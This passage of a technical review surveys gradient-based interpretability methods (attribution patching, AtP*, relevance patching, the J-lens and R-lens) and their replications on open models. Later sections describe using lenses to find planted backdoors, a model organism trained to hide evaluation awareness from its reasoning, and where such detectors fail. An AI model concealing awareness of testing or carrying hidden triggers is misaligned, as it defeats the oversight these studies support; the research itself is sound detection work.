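Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on indirect-object identification. They optimized a direction in one MLP's hidden activations to make the model choose the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's entire hidden activation slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in these hidden activations have no effect on the MLP's output, so there are many such directions for an optimizer to use.

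They argue that patches to the residual stream, which the J-lens works on, are less prone to this illusion. In the same model, they computed the gradient of later heads' attention scores with respect to the residual stream and patched along that gradient. This reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 106.5% after they removed the part of the direction with no causal effect.

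If moving along a direction never affects the output, the derivative along it is always zero. A J-lens vector is an average of gradients, so it has no component in that direction and can't be the exact mixture that Makelov and colleagues describe, although a vector fitted to data can. A J-lens vector could still include a direction that affects the output only in contexts unlike the one under study.

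Patching without the lens is a further check. In the illusion, patching the whole component has little effect, because the normally inactive direction has the same value on both inputs. In their arithmetic experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues patched without J-lens directions. They added the difference between the average activations for two values of an intermediate, and this changed the answer. The effect of these intermediates therefore doesn't depend on choosing a J-lens direction.

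## Experiments that change how attention, normalization and gates are linearized

Intervention tests can show that a surrogate is wrong, but not which later operation caused the error. To look for the cause, researchers change how the backward pass treats one kind of operation but leave the forward pass unchanged. For example, if treating the softmax differently brings an estimate closer to exact patching, the softmax's slope was a source of the error.

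### A saturated attention weight

Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions, and the first position's score is 8 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. If a patch lowers the difference by 10, to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the softmax's slope at the starting point is 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a change of only −0.003. If a patch instead raises the difference from −2 to 8, the starting slope is 0.105 and the gradient predicts a rise of 1.05, which would take the weight above 1.

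Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B when they patched activations from a prompt about Beijing and China into one about Barcelona and Spain. Many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention scores. In many of these cases, the patch changed an attention weight substantially.

Their improved method, AtP*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. If Δw_j is the exact change in the weight on position j, the estimate is

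Σ Δw_j · ∂M/∂w_j,

where M is the metric. Suppose M rises by 2 for each unit of weight on the first position and by 0.5 for each unit on the second. The estimate for the example above is −0.88 × 2 + 0.88 × 0.5 = −1.32, while ordinary attribution patching gives −0.005.

The correction for queries combines the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other, which takes about as much computation as the model's normal attention. Keys are harder because each one affects attention from every later position, so the computation for the simplest procedure grows with the cube of the prompt's length. However, changing one key leaves the weights on all other positions in the same proportions, so a single number describes the whole change and the computation grows only with the square of the length. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

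Zhang and Wang object that AtP* deals only with the nonlinearity next to the patched component, while they trace most of the error to the network further downstream. AtP* does treat everything after the softmax as linear. But it uses the exact change in the attention weights, whereas the correction that failed in their tests added the component's local curvature. When a query or key feeds a saturated softmax, that softmax can cause nearly all of the error.

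### Dropping layers from the backward pass

AtP* also addresses components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. In the earlier example, a component had a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, and a small error in the indirect part reduced the estimated total from 1 to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop to reduce such cancellations. They block the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, compute the estimate, and repeat this for every layer. They add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by L − 1, where L is the number of layers.

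Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 10, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The score is 10.1 / 11 = 0.92. This is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, since the same component in a 36-layer model would score 0.30. But both scores are far above 0.01, so the component is much more likely to reach the exact patching stage.

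GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that attribution patching had placed far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

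### What AtP* finds and what it may miss

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the most important components and confirm them by exact patching. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, including patching components in random order or in groups. AtP* missed fewer components than plain attribution patching. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

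GradDrop's benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on another. They therefore recommend the full AtP* method for a single prompt pair, only the softmax correction for attention components across many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons across many pairs. These recommendations concern finding components. They compared ranks and did not test whether AtP* estimates effect sizes accurately.

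They also describe how to bound the effects of components that the search missed. The procedure patches random subsets of components together, including each component with probability p. It estimates a component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. With enough samples, a statistical test can then find the smallest threshold θ for which a researcher can say with, for instance, 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect of θ or more.

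The bound relies on the components' effects being roughly additive. Kramár and colleagues show that when components interact in pairs, each estimate is biased by p times the sum of that component's interactions with the others. If p is 0.01 and the interactions sum to −20, the bias is −0.2, which could hide a real effect of 0.2. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the test needs more samples.

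### When two positions hold the same information

Computing the softmax exactly doesn't help if a head reads the same information from two places. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. They call this attention self-repair. Removing both scores changes the output to 0.

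Let s_k be the weight on position k and g_k the derivative of the output z with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the score a_j is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ s_k (g_j − g_k),

with the sum running over the other positions. It vanishes when all positions with substantial weight have the same g. In this case, the gradient, AtP* and exact patching of a single score all agree on an effect of zero, so the linearization isn't at fault. The score has no effect on its own, even though the head's output depends on the two scores together.

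Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate such joint effects. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the weights more equal. Suppose the three positions have scores of 8, 8 and 0, and g is 1, 1 and 0. The ordinary derivative for the first score is 0.00008. At a temperature of 4, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the derivative rises to about 0.007. GIM also treats the divisor in normalization as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. These last two changes together gave much larger gains than either alone.

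GIM scored best on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of methods for finding circuits. But when Zhang and Wang checked its estimates against exact patches of single attention heads, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching, on indirect-object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, and 78% compared with 52% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B.

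These results are compatible. Testing a circuit means replacing everything outside it at once, so a method that gives both redundant positions a score of zero may drop both and break the circuit. GIM gives each a positive score, which protects the circuit but counts as an error when scores are compared with the effects of single patches. Zhang and Wang also conclude that the two uses have different targets, so a researcher must first decide whether the question is about one component or several together.

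### Rules for normalization and gates

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) freezes the normalization divisor, one of several changes it takes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older family of methods for explaining a network's output. LRP divides the output among the activations of the last layer, then passes these shares back one layer at a time. The share of activation a_i is a_i ρ_i, where the coefficient ρ_i replaces the gradient. Each operation has special rules for passing back the shares, designed to keep their total constant from layer to layer.

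| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalization | The divisor |
| Activation functions such as Swish | The factor that multiplies the input |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Product of two branches in an MLP | Half of the product, which halves the gradient |
| Linear layer | Nothing, in the simplest version |

The rules for normalization, activation functions and attention linearize these components in the same way as Golden's detached Jacobian. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient ∇M in the attribution patching formula with the resulting coefficients ρ, so a component's estimated effect is ρ · d instead of ∇M · d. RelP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

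A small example shows why freezing the divisor can help with large patches. Suppose normalization scales every vector to length 1 and the starting vector is (5, 0).

| New vector | True change after normalization | Tangent | Frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (5, 0.5) | (−0.005, 0.10) | (0, 0.10) | (0, 0.10) |
| (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

When a patch replaces the vector with another of the same length, the divisor stays the same, so the frozen version is exact, while the tangent misses the loss of the original direction. When a patch only lengthens the vector, the tangent is exact and the frozen version wrongly predicts an effect. Kramár and colleagues expected patches between prompts to resemble the first case but left testing this to others. They reasoned that the two activations usually have similar lengths but can point in quite different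 directions.

### Relevance patching against exact patches

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and relevance patching on IOI. They built 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names, patched activations exactly, and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the exact effects. Relevance patching was more accurate across eight models from four families, with the largest gains for residual-stream vectors and MLP outputs. In the most extreme case, the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

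Relevance patching also found circuits of sparse features that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needs gradients at several points along a path.

The large gain for residual-stream vectors is what we would expect if normalization causes much of the error, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Relevance patching changes several rules at once, so any one of them or a combination could have caused the improvement. The correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size.

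Like other methods that freeze attention, the attention rule can't detect components that matter only because they change which positions a head attends to. AtP* was designed to find those components, and Edin and colleagues reject the rule because it discards this information. The IOI test did not measure how much this matters, since it scored the outputs of attention and not its queries and keys.

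### Variants of the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar experiments on the J-lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues fitted several variants of the lens. Some froze the attention weights by blocking gradients through queries and keys. Others counted only effects on the current token or only effects on later tokens, or used the last layer as the target instead of the penultimate one. They combined prompts by the mean or the median, and tested how well each variant recovered hidden intermediate concepts and how removing the lens's directions affected the model.

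The results were fairly consistent across variants. Using the penultimate layer and the mean recovered slightly more intermediates. Freezing attention could increase the effect of removing a direction. Neither leaving out the first few tokens of each text nor leaving out tokens followed by punctuation helped much.

Freezing attention thus matters much less for the J-lens than the softmax correction does for attribution patching. One likely reason is that the J-lens averages over contexts. A small change to an activation shifts attention differently depending on the rest of the text, so the contributions from these shifts may largely cancel in the average. They would then add mostly noise, which would also explain why blocking them can make the directions more effective. But the increase in effectiveness is weak evidence, because general damage would also raise this measure.

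None of these variants changed the slopes of normalization or of the MLPs. The R-lens, released in August 2026, changes both but leaves attention unchanged.

### The R-lens

The R-lens is a J-lens that applies three of the LRP rules in the backward pass. It treats the divisor as a constant wherever the model normalizes the residual stream, treats the sigmoid factor in Swish as a constant, and halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two branches. Everything else, including the averaging and the final readout, stays the same.

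One reason to freeze the divisor in a lens is that the lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation h, and the ordinary derivative of normalization discards any change along h. Suppose only one MLP block remains, so that the final vector is h + MLP(norm(h)). Multiplying the Jacobian at h by h then gives h. This removes the MLP's contribution, which a frozen divisor would keep, and makes the readout the same as the logit lens's. Averaging the Jacobian over other activations makes the loss only partial, but it should still weaken whatever an activation shares with most others.

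The developers compared the two lenses on five kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. They measured how often the concept was among the top ten words, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that sends each token through only some of its MLPs). It did better on all the others. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token.

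Part of the lead over the J-lens on mixture-of-experts models may come from tuning. For these models, the developers also froze the weights that assign tokens to experts, and they tried several multipliers for the expert that every token uses, a setting with no counterpart in the J-lens. The tuning doesn't affect the results on ordinary models, where the two lenses differ only in the three rules.

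The R-lens and J-lens differed most clearly in early layers. At the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at about layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked it in the top 1,000. The J-lens's early readouts often contained fragments such as "zinho" and "euw", which were much rarer with the R-lens.

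The developers also removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the model's activations on 30 two-step questions, and sampled eight answers to each question before and after. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions when the directions were removed only in the first half of the layers. The result suggests that the model uses the R-lens directions. But removing a direction can also reduce accuracy because the activation has a large component along it, so the removal changes the activation more. Removing an equally large component along an unrelated direction, as a control, would separate the two explanations.

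### Are the early layers empty?

Gurnee and colleagues describe J-lens readouts in roughly the first third of the network as noisy and mostly uninterpretable. They take this as one sign that the model's global workspace, the small set of concepts it can report and use in reasoning, forms only after those layers. The developers of the R-lens reject this explanation because a different backward pass yields meaningful words from the same activations. Linear approximations were already known to have larger errors far from the output, so noisy readouts would be expected there even if the layers held a lot of information.

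The R-lens examples show that the J-lens misses information in early layers. Both lenses are fixed linear maps, fitted without being given the correct concepts, so the R-lens would be unlikely to rank "Italy" first at "Verona" unless the activation contained something related to Italy.

However, the activation may contain only the word "Verona". As in the earlier example of France and Paris, an averaged map includes a later lookup if that lookup is nearly linear, so the R-lens may show what the next layers will add. The same applies to "Japan" at "sushi". To estimate how early the information is available, the developers trained linear classifiers to tell ten concepts apart, such as ten athletes. The R-lens came closer than the J-lens to the earliest layer where these classifiers succeeded. But recognizing Michael Jordan is easier than retrieving his sport, so the classifiers don't establish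 when "basketball" is present. For landmarks, the R-lens showed the answer even before the classifiers succeeded, as one would expect if it sometimes shows what later layers will add.

*U-Space* independently compared the R-lens with the matching J-lens for Qwen3.5-27B and found that the R-lens was no better in early layers. The developers had fitted both lenses on the same data. At every layer, *U-Space* measured how strongly the activation at the end of the model's reasoning aligned with words such as "doubtful" and "unclear", and how well this alignment predicted a wrong answer. The two lenses gave similar results across layers.

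The comparison covers one model and one random seed, but it is consistent with the examples above. "Sushi" and "Verona" nearly determine their countries, so early layers can supply the country from the word itself or its neighbours. The marker that ends a model's reasoning is the same token every time, so to represent doubt about the reasoning, the model has to collect information from many earlier positions. It may not have done so in the first few layers, in which case no change to the backward pass can reveal the doubt there.

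Other evidence of a real change at about this depth doesn't depend on reading words from a lens. Gurnee and colleagues fed their model blends of the input vectors for two concepts. In early layers, activations shifted gradually as the blend moved from one concept to the other. The shift became much sharper between about 21 and 42% of the way through the network, even in the part of the activation that remained after they removed its strongest J-lens directions. The R-lens results show that early layers hold readable information, so the noise in early readouts comes at least partly from the linearization. They don't show that the workspace starts earlier, because early layers can hold readable information and still process concepts differently from later ones.

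### What a modified gradient estimates

The ordinary gradient is guaranteed only to give the right effect for a small enough change. AtP*'s softmax correction keeps this guarantee, because for a tiny patch the exact change in an attention weight equals the slope times the change in the score. The corrected value still estimates the effect of a single patch. GradDrop adds up absolute values from several altered backward passes, so its result doesn't estimate that effect, but it is useful for flagging components that deserve an exact test.

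The guarantee no longer holds under the rule that halves gradients at products. Edin and colleagues justify the rule with an example in which a model multiplies an input X by 4 to get a query and by 5 to get a key. The attention score is then 20X², which is 180 at X = 3.

| Change in X | True change in score | Ordinary gradient | Halved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
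| 3 to 2 | −100 | −120 | −60 |
| 3 to 2.9 | −11.8 | −12 | −6 |

Halving is exact when X drops to zero, the case that Edin and colleagues use. For a positive X that shrinks by less than half, the ordinary gradient is more accurate. Halving is also wrong if a patch changes the query but not the key, because the product is then linear in the query and the ordinary gradient is exact.

LRP's rules keep the total of the shares constant so that they account for the output. This constrains how one output is divided up, but it doesn't guarantee anything about interventions. In the version without halving, the coefficients are the exact gradient of a different network, in which a patch can't change the divisors, gates or attention weights. How well they predict effects in the real network has to be tested. Relevance patching's correlations with exact patches are good evidence for IOI, but they may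 not hold for other tasks or smaller changes.

The R-lens loses a guarantee in the same way. By definition, a small push along a word's J-lens vector raises that word's score on average. An R-lens vector comes from altered gradients, so a push along it could in principle leave the score unchanged or lower it. A successful intervention is therefore more informative with the R-lens than with the J-lens, because the R-lens's definition doesn't ensure it. Swapping two concepts and checking for the specific new answer would be a stronger test than measuring a loss of accuracy, as the developers did.

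## Replications and tests on other models and tasks

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on Claude models, whose weights are not public. Other researchers have since fitted it to open models, most of them much smaller, and tried lenses on new tasks such as reading image tokens and finding hidden backdoors. Attribution patching worked on one robot-control model and failed on another, so a lens that works on one model may also fail on another.

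### Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. The results appear in Nanda's part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They used 25 prompts instead of 1,000 and skipped the first four tokens of each, where activations were unusually large. They wrote new test questions to suit the model's abilities, so the scores aren't comparable with Claude's.

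The measure for readouts was the harmonic mean of the hidden concept's rank. This favours occasional successes, since ranks of 1 and 1,000 average to about 2. The measure for swaps was the change in the probability of the new correct answer.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Held for readouts and swaps |
| Typos | Held |
| Association | Low scores, but related words ranked well |
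| Multi-hop questions | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Telling the model to think of something | Moderate success |

Nanda's team counts association as a success because its questions accepted only one correct word, which made the test very hard.

The multi-hop result matters most because it removes the main reason for thinking the swap changed an intermediate step. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may share a general French direction. Swapping France for China would then promote "Beijing" directly, even if the model never computed the country as a separate step. On Claude, the timing of the swaps counted against this explanation. On Qwen, answer swaps worked better than intermediate swaps overall, and about equally well on some prompts. Nanda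 suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained many pairs like France and Paris, and harder questions would test this.

Nanda says that either a mistake in the replication or a weaker model could explain the poetry and arithmetic results. If Qwen doesn't compute the intermediate values in a single pass, no lens could show them. Gurnee and colleagues had patched intermediate values for arithmetic in Claude without using the lens, and the same experiment on Qwen would show whether it computes such values too.

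What a lens can show also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and on ambiguous sentences the J-lens often showed tokens meaning "what does it mean". In a model without such tokens, the J-lens would have no single token to show for this concept. Steering Qwen away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize puns and rhymes. The evidence is preliminary, since the team picked the prompts by hand and removing the tokens' directions had little effect.

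### Models small enough for a laptop

*JLence*, a reimplementation of the J-lens for laptops, covers two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. According to its documentation, five of six findings held, but one of the five is a check that the code is correct, and the developer describes another as anecdotal.

One of the remaining three is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first, with "France" just behind, from layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens ranked "Paris" first. This is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than it seems, because the tower is in Paris.

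The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens varied with model size. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens matched the model's own top token at least as often as the J-lens did. The J-lens did better on the 7-billion-parameter version, matching the top token 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

Swapping France for China changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the models named. As a control, the developer applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where the answer should not change. The probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital stayed near 0.5% on Qwen2.5-7B but reached 72% on Gemma-2-9b. The swap on Gemma must have replaced something that European countries share, so its success on France doesn't show that the direction represents France specifically.

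Selectivity was the finding that did not replicate. In Claude, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named but not the language in which it continued a passage. In all three models where the developer tried this swap, the continuation changed to French too. Removing 40 J-lens directions from Gemma lowered its multi-step reasoning score by 35.6%, but removing 40 random directions lowered it by 31.8%. The developer attributes these differences from Claude to the models' size, but Gurnee and colleagues also used a different method, choosing the directions to remove separately for each input.

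### GPT-2

A failed replication on GPT-2 seems to contradict the original results more directly. Its author, a self-described beginner, fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences and later on 150. The code passed two checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly with the identity matrix, and its gradients agreed with numerical estimates.

The main test compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and better at only 1 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, where their ranks were 220 and 221 respectively. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was never worse than 43.

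The J-lens also predicted the next token worst on Claude, so this result is weak evidence about hidden intermediates. The replication's second test, which is harder to dismiss, scored tokens one to five positions ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave these tokens log probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, making them thousands of times less likely. However, the J-lens sums effects over all later positions, so it doesn't forecast the token at any particular distance.

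The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction to it has little to improve. The replication tested models with at most 355 million parameters and included no interventions. It still shows that the J-lens isn't always better than the logit lens at predicting tokens from middle layers.

It also found that a fitting choice with little effect on Claude can have a large effect on other models. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each sequence during fitting improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse in the comparison at every layer.

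### Words that rank high on any input

The replication found that most of the lenses' apparent success at the first layer came from a fixed bonus for each token. GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed vector, which the unembedding turns into this bonus. The bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Frequent tokens are often the correct next token, so the bonus improves the rank a lens gives the correct token, whatever the activation contains. Without it, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens.

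A few outlier coordinates can also be mistaken for structure. With only the largest 1% of its matrix entries kept, the J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine, all filler such as commas and spaces. The kept entries came from two coordinates in which GPT-2's activations are known to be extremely large. Counting the distinct top tokens is an easy way to catch this.

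Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found a related problem when they searched for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger turns on. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, took the main directions in which each layer's weights had changed, and decoded those directions into words. If a model had been trained to bring up whales, a good readout would rank "whale" near the top.

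Decoding with the J-lens instead of the logit lens improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank obtained by combining the layers, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated words in many layers. For example, if ten irrelevant words outrank the target in every layer, combining the layers can bring the target to the top when those words differ from layer to layer, but leaves it eleventh when they are always the same.

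A refinement called the J++-lens did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar activations and gives little or negative weight to clusters with incoherent readouts. It also changes the backward pass, as the R-lens does. Its developers, Ayonrinde and Lindsey, fitted the weights on questions with known intermediates that were unrelated to backdoors, so the gain doesn't come from training on the test.

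Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, refusal words had looked like a detection, but the control showed that they weren't. Comparing with the original model alone would not have revealed this.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) treated each pass as a separate set of layers and fitted J-lenses to two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 ran a block of four layers sixteen times in their tests.

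The lens showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops when its target was the model's final state. Wang and Reid then fitted lenses that targeted the end of each loop. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, these showed "Italy" from the second loop onwards, so the first lens had missed content that was there. In the first loop, the new lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear", so the model had probably not identified the country yet.

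To find where the averaged map fails, researchers used it to carry an activation to a later layer known to represent "Italy", then checked whether "Italy" could still be recovered.

| Map | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity of states | Carries "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, second loop to third | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

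The map between Ouro's loops had a higher overall similarity than Qwen's map but did not preserve the concept. Overall similarity is therefore a poor test of whether a lens can recover a particular word.

Wang and Reid think the failure reflects Ouro's architecture. Ouro is trained to predict the next token from the state at the end of every loop. They argue that each loop converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and that the next loop converts them back nonlinearly. Huginn isn't trained this way, and an answer it found in the second or third pass stayed readable through all sixteen, as long as the lens's target was no more than about two passes away.

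Averaging also loses a concept if the network carries it forward linearly but along a different direction for each prompt, as in the "opposite day" example, so the failed average alone doesn't establish this mechanism. Applying a prompt's own Jacobian across the boundary would help separate the two explanations.

Some evidence about Huginn doesn't rely on the lens alone. The model receives its encoded input again at every pass. When Wang and Reid removed this input from the eighth pass onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about chance. Strongly weakening the input also changed the model's next token on all eight prompts, even when it was weakened only in the last four passes. The state apparently holds information for about two passes without a fresh copy of the input, which matches the range of the lens.

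Another test compares a map fitted across a long span of layers with the product of two maps fitted across its two parts. The chain rule makes them equal on a single prompt, but they can differ when each map is an average over contexts. For example, if both parts have slope 1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half, the average of their product is 1, but the product of their averages is 0. The cosine similarity between the long map and the product was 0.94 to 1.00 on Ouro when the span was split at the end of a loop, 0.69 to 0.95 on Qwen, and 0.25 to 0.84 on Huginn. Researchers can therefore fit Ouro's loops separately and multiply the results, but this wouldn't work on Huginn.

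Distance to the target can also create false trends. The number of readable concepts seemed to grow with depth when only four targets were spread over Huginn's sixteen passes, but it was roughly constant through most of the network when there was a target at the end of every pass.

### Image tokens

Some models process images by converting each patch into a vector and feeding it to a language model as if it were a word. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether lenses can describe these vectors. They kept the language models fixed and trained only the part that converts the patches. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of a lens's top five words related to the patch or to the rest of the image.

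| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pair and did worse on the other three. LatentLens instead matches each vector to the most similar activations among those the language model produces on millions of image captions. Its success suggests that the vectors held readable content all along.

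The tuned lens probably failed because it learns to match the model's output, which at an image token need not describe the patch. The model's training loss covered only the words of the caption. A tuned lens can therefore predict the output at an image token accurately without describing the patch. On OLMo, the tuned lens helped in early layers but fell 31 to 44 points behind the logit lens in late ones, where it should come closest to the model's output.

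LatentLens has an advantage in this comparison because its captions contain many words for visible things. But early in the training of the OLMo model, the same method described only about 12% of the patches, so chance matches explain little of the final score. Krojer and colleagues later found that, on three ready-made models, a few stored activations were the nearest match for most patches, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each coordinate removed this artefact.

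### Detecting unspoken awareness of tests

Labelled examples let researchers score a lens as a detector. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to write the symbol § in its answer when it recognizes an evaluation and to avoid mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not under evaluation cut the rate of the symbol to below 1%, so the symbol is a reasonable label for evaluation awareness.

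They fitted a J-lens on the original model and applied it to the trained one. They built 22 readouts from the probability the lens gave to lists of words about evaluation, deployment and unrelated topics, averaged over layers 24 to 58. The best readout used an extended word list and subtracted the deployment score from the evaluation score. It worked best just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's readout | J-lens, extended list | Best linear probe |
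|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The researchers fixed the layers in advance, but 0.717 is the best result from many readouts and positions, so it is probably somewhat too high. The gap between the two J-lens columns shows that the choice of words mattered as much as the lens.

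A simple text rule did better than any of these on BBH. The BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A method can therefore score high on such data without detecting awareness.

A low score is also ambiguous because the symbol comes at the end, and the model may recognize the test only while reasoning. Repeated runs on the same prompt usually agreed, so the prompt largely determines the outcome, but the model may not have computed it at the point of the readout. Trained probes on the same activations did no better overall, which suggests the J-lens isn't the only problem.

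In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader reports another comparison with a text baseline, using a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the reader had required in advance. On control inputs without the hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader describes as chance. If the score is an AUC, however, chance is 0.5, and the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies above it.

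### Topics and concealment

A detector may also respond to the subject of a prompt. *A topic detector not a lie detector* (2026), a pilot study that used about $14 of computation, paired 95 politically sensitive questions with harmless ones. For example, it paired "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" with the same question about Iceland. It measured how strongly a J-lens on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B showed relevant words that the model left out of its answer.

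The J-lens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97 with proper nouns, compared with 0.72 for the logit lens. Its AUC was only 0.55 with all types of words. Questions about China that touched on nothing sensitive produced 89% of the same signal, so the lens was mostly detecting the topic. A search for the word "Taiwan" would distinguish the pair above just as well.

The author then trained the model to give the approved answers consistently, expecting the signal to fall if the model no longer had anything to conceal. The signal instead rose to 130% of its original level. The signal for unrelated words also rose, to 115%, so the training may have disturbed the measurement itself.

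### When a readout shows nothing

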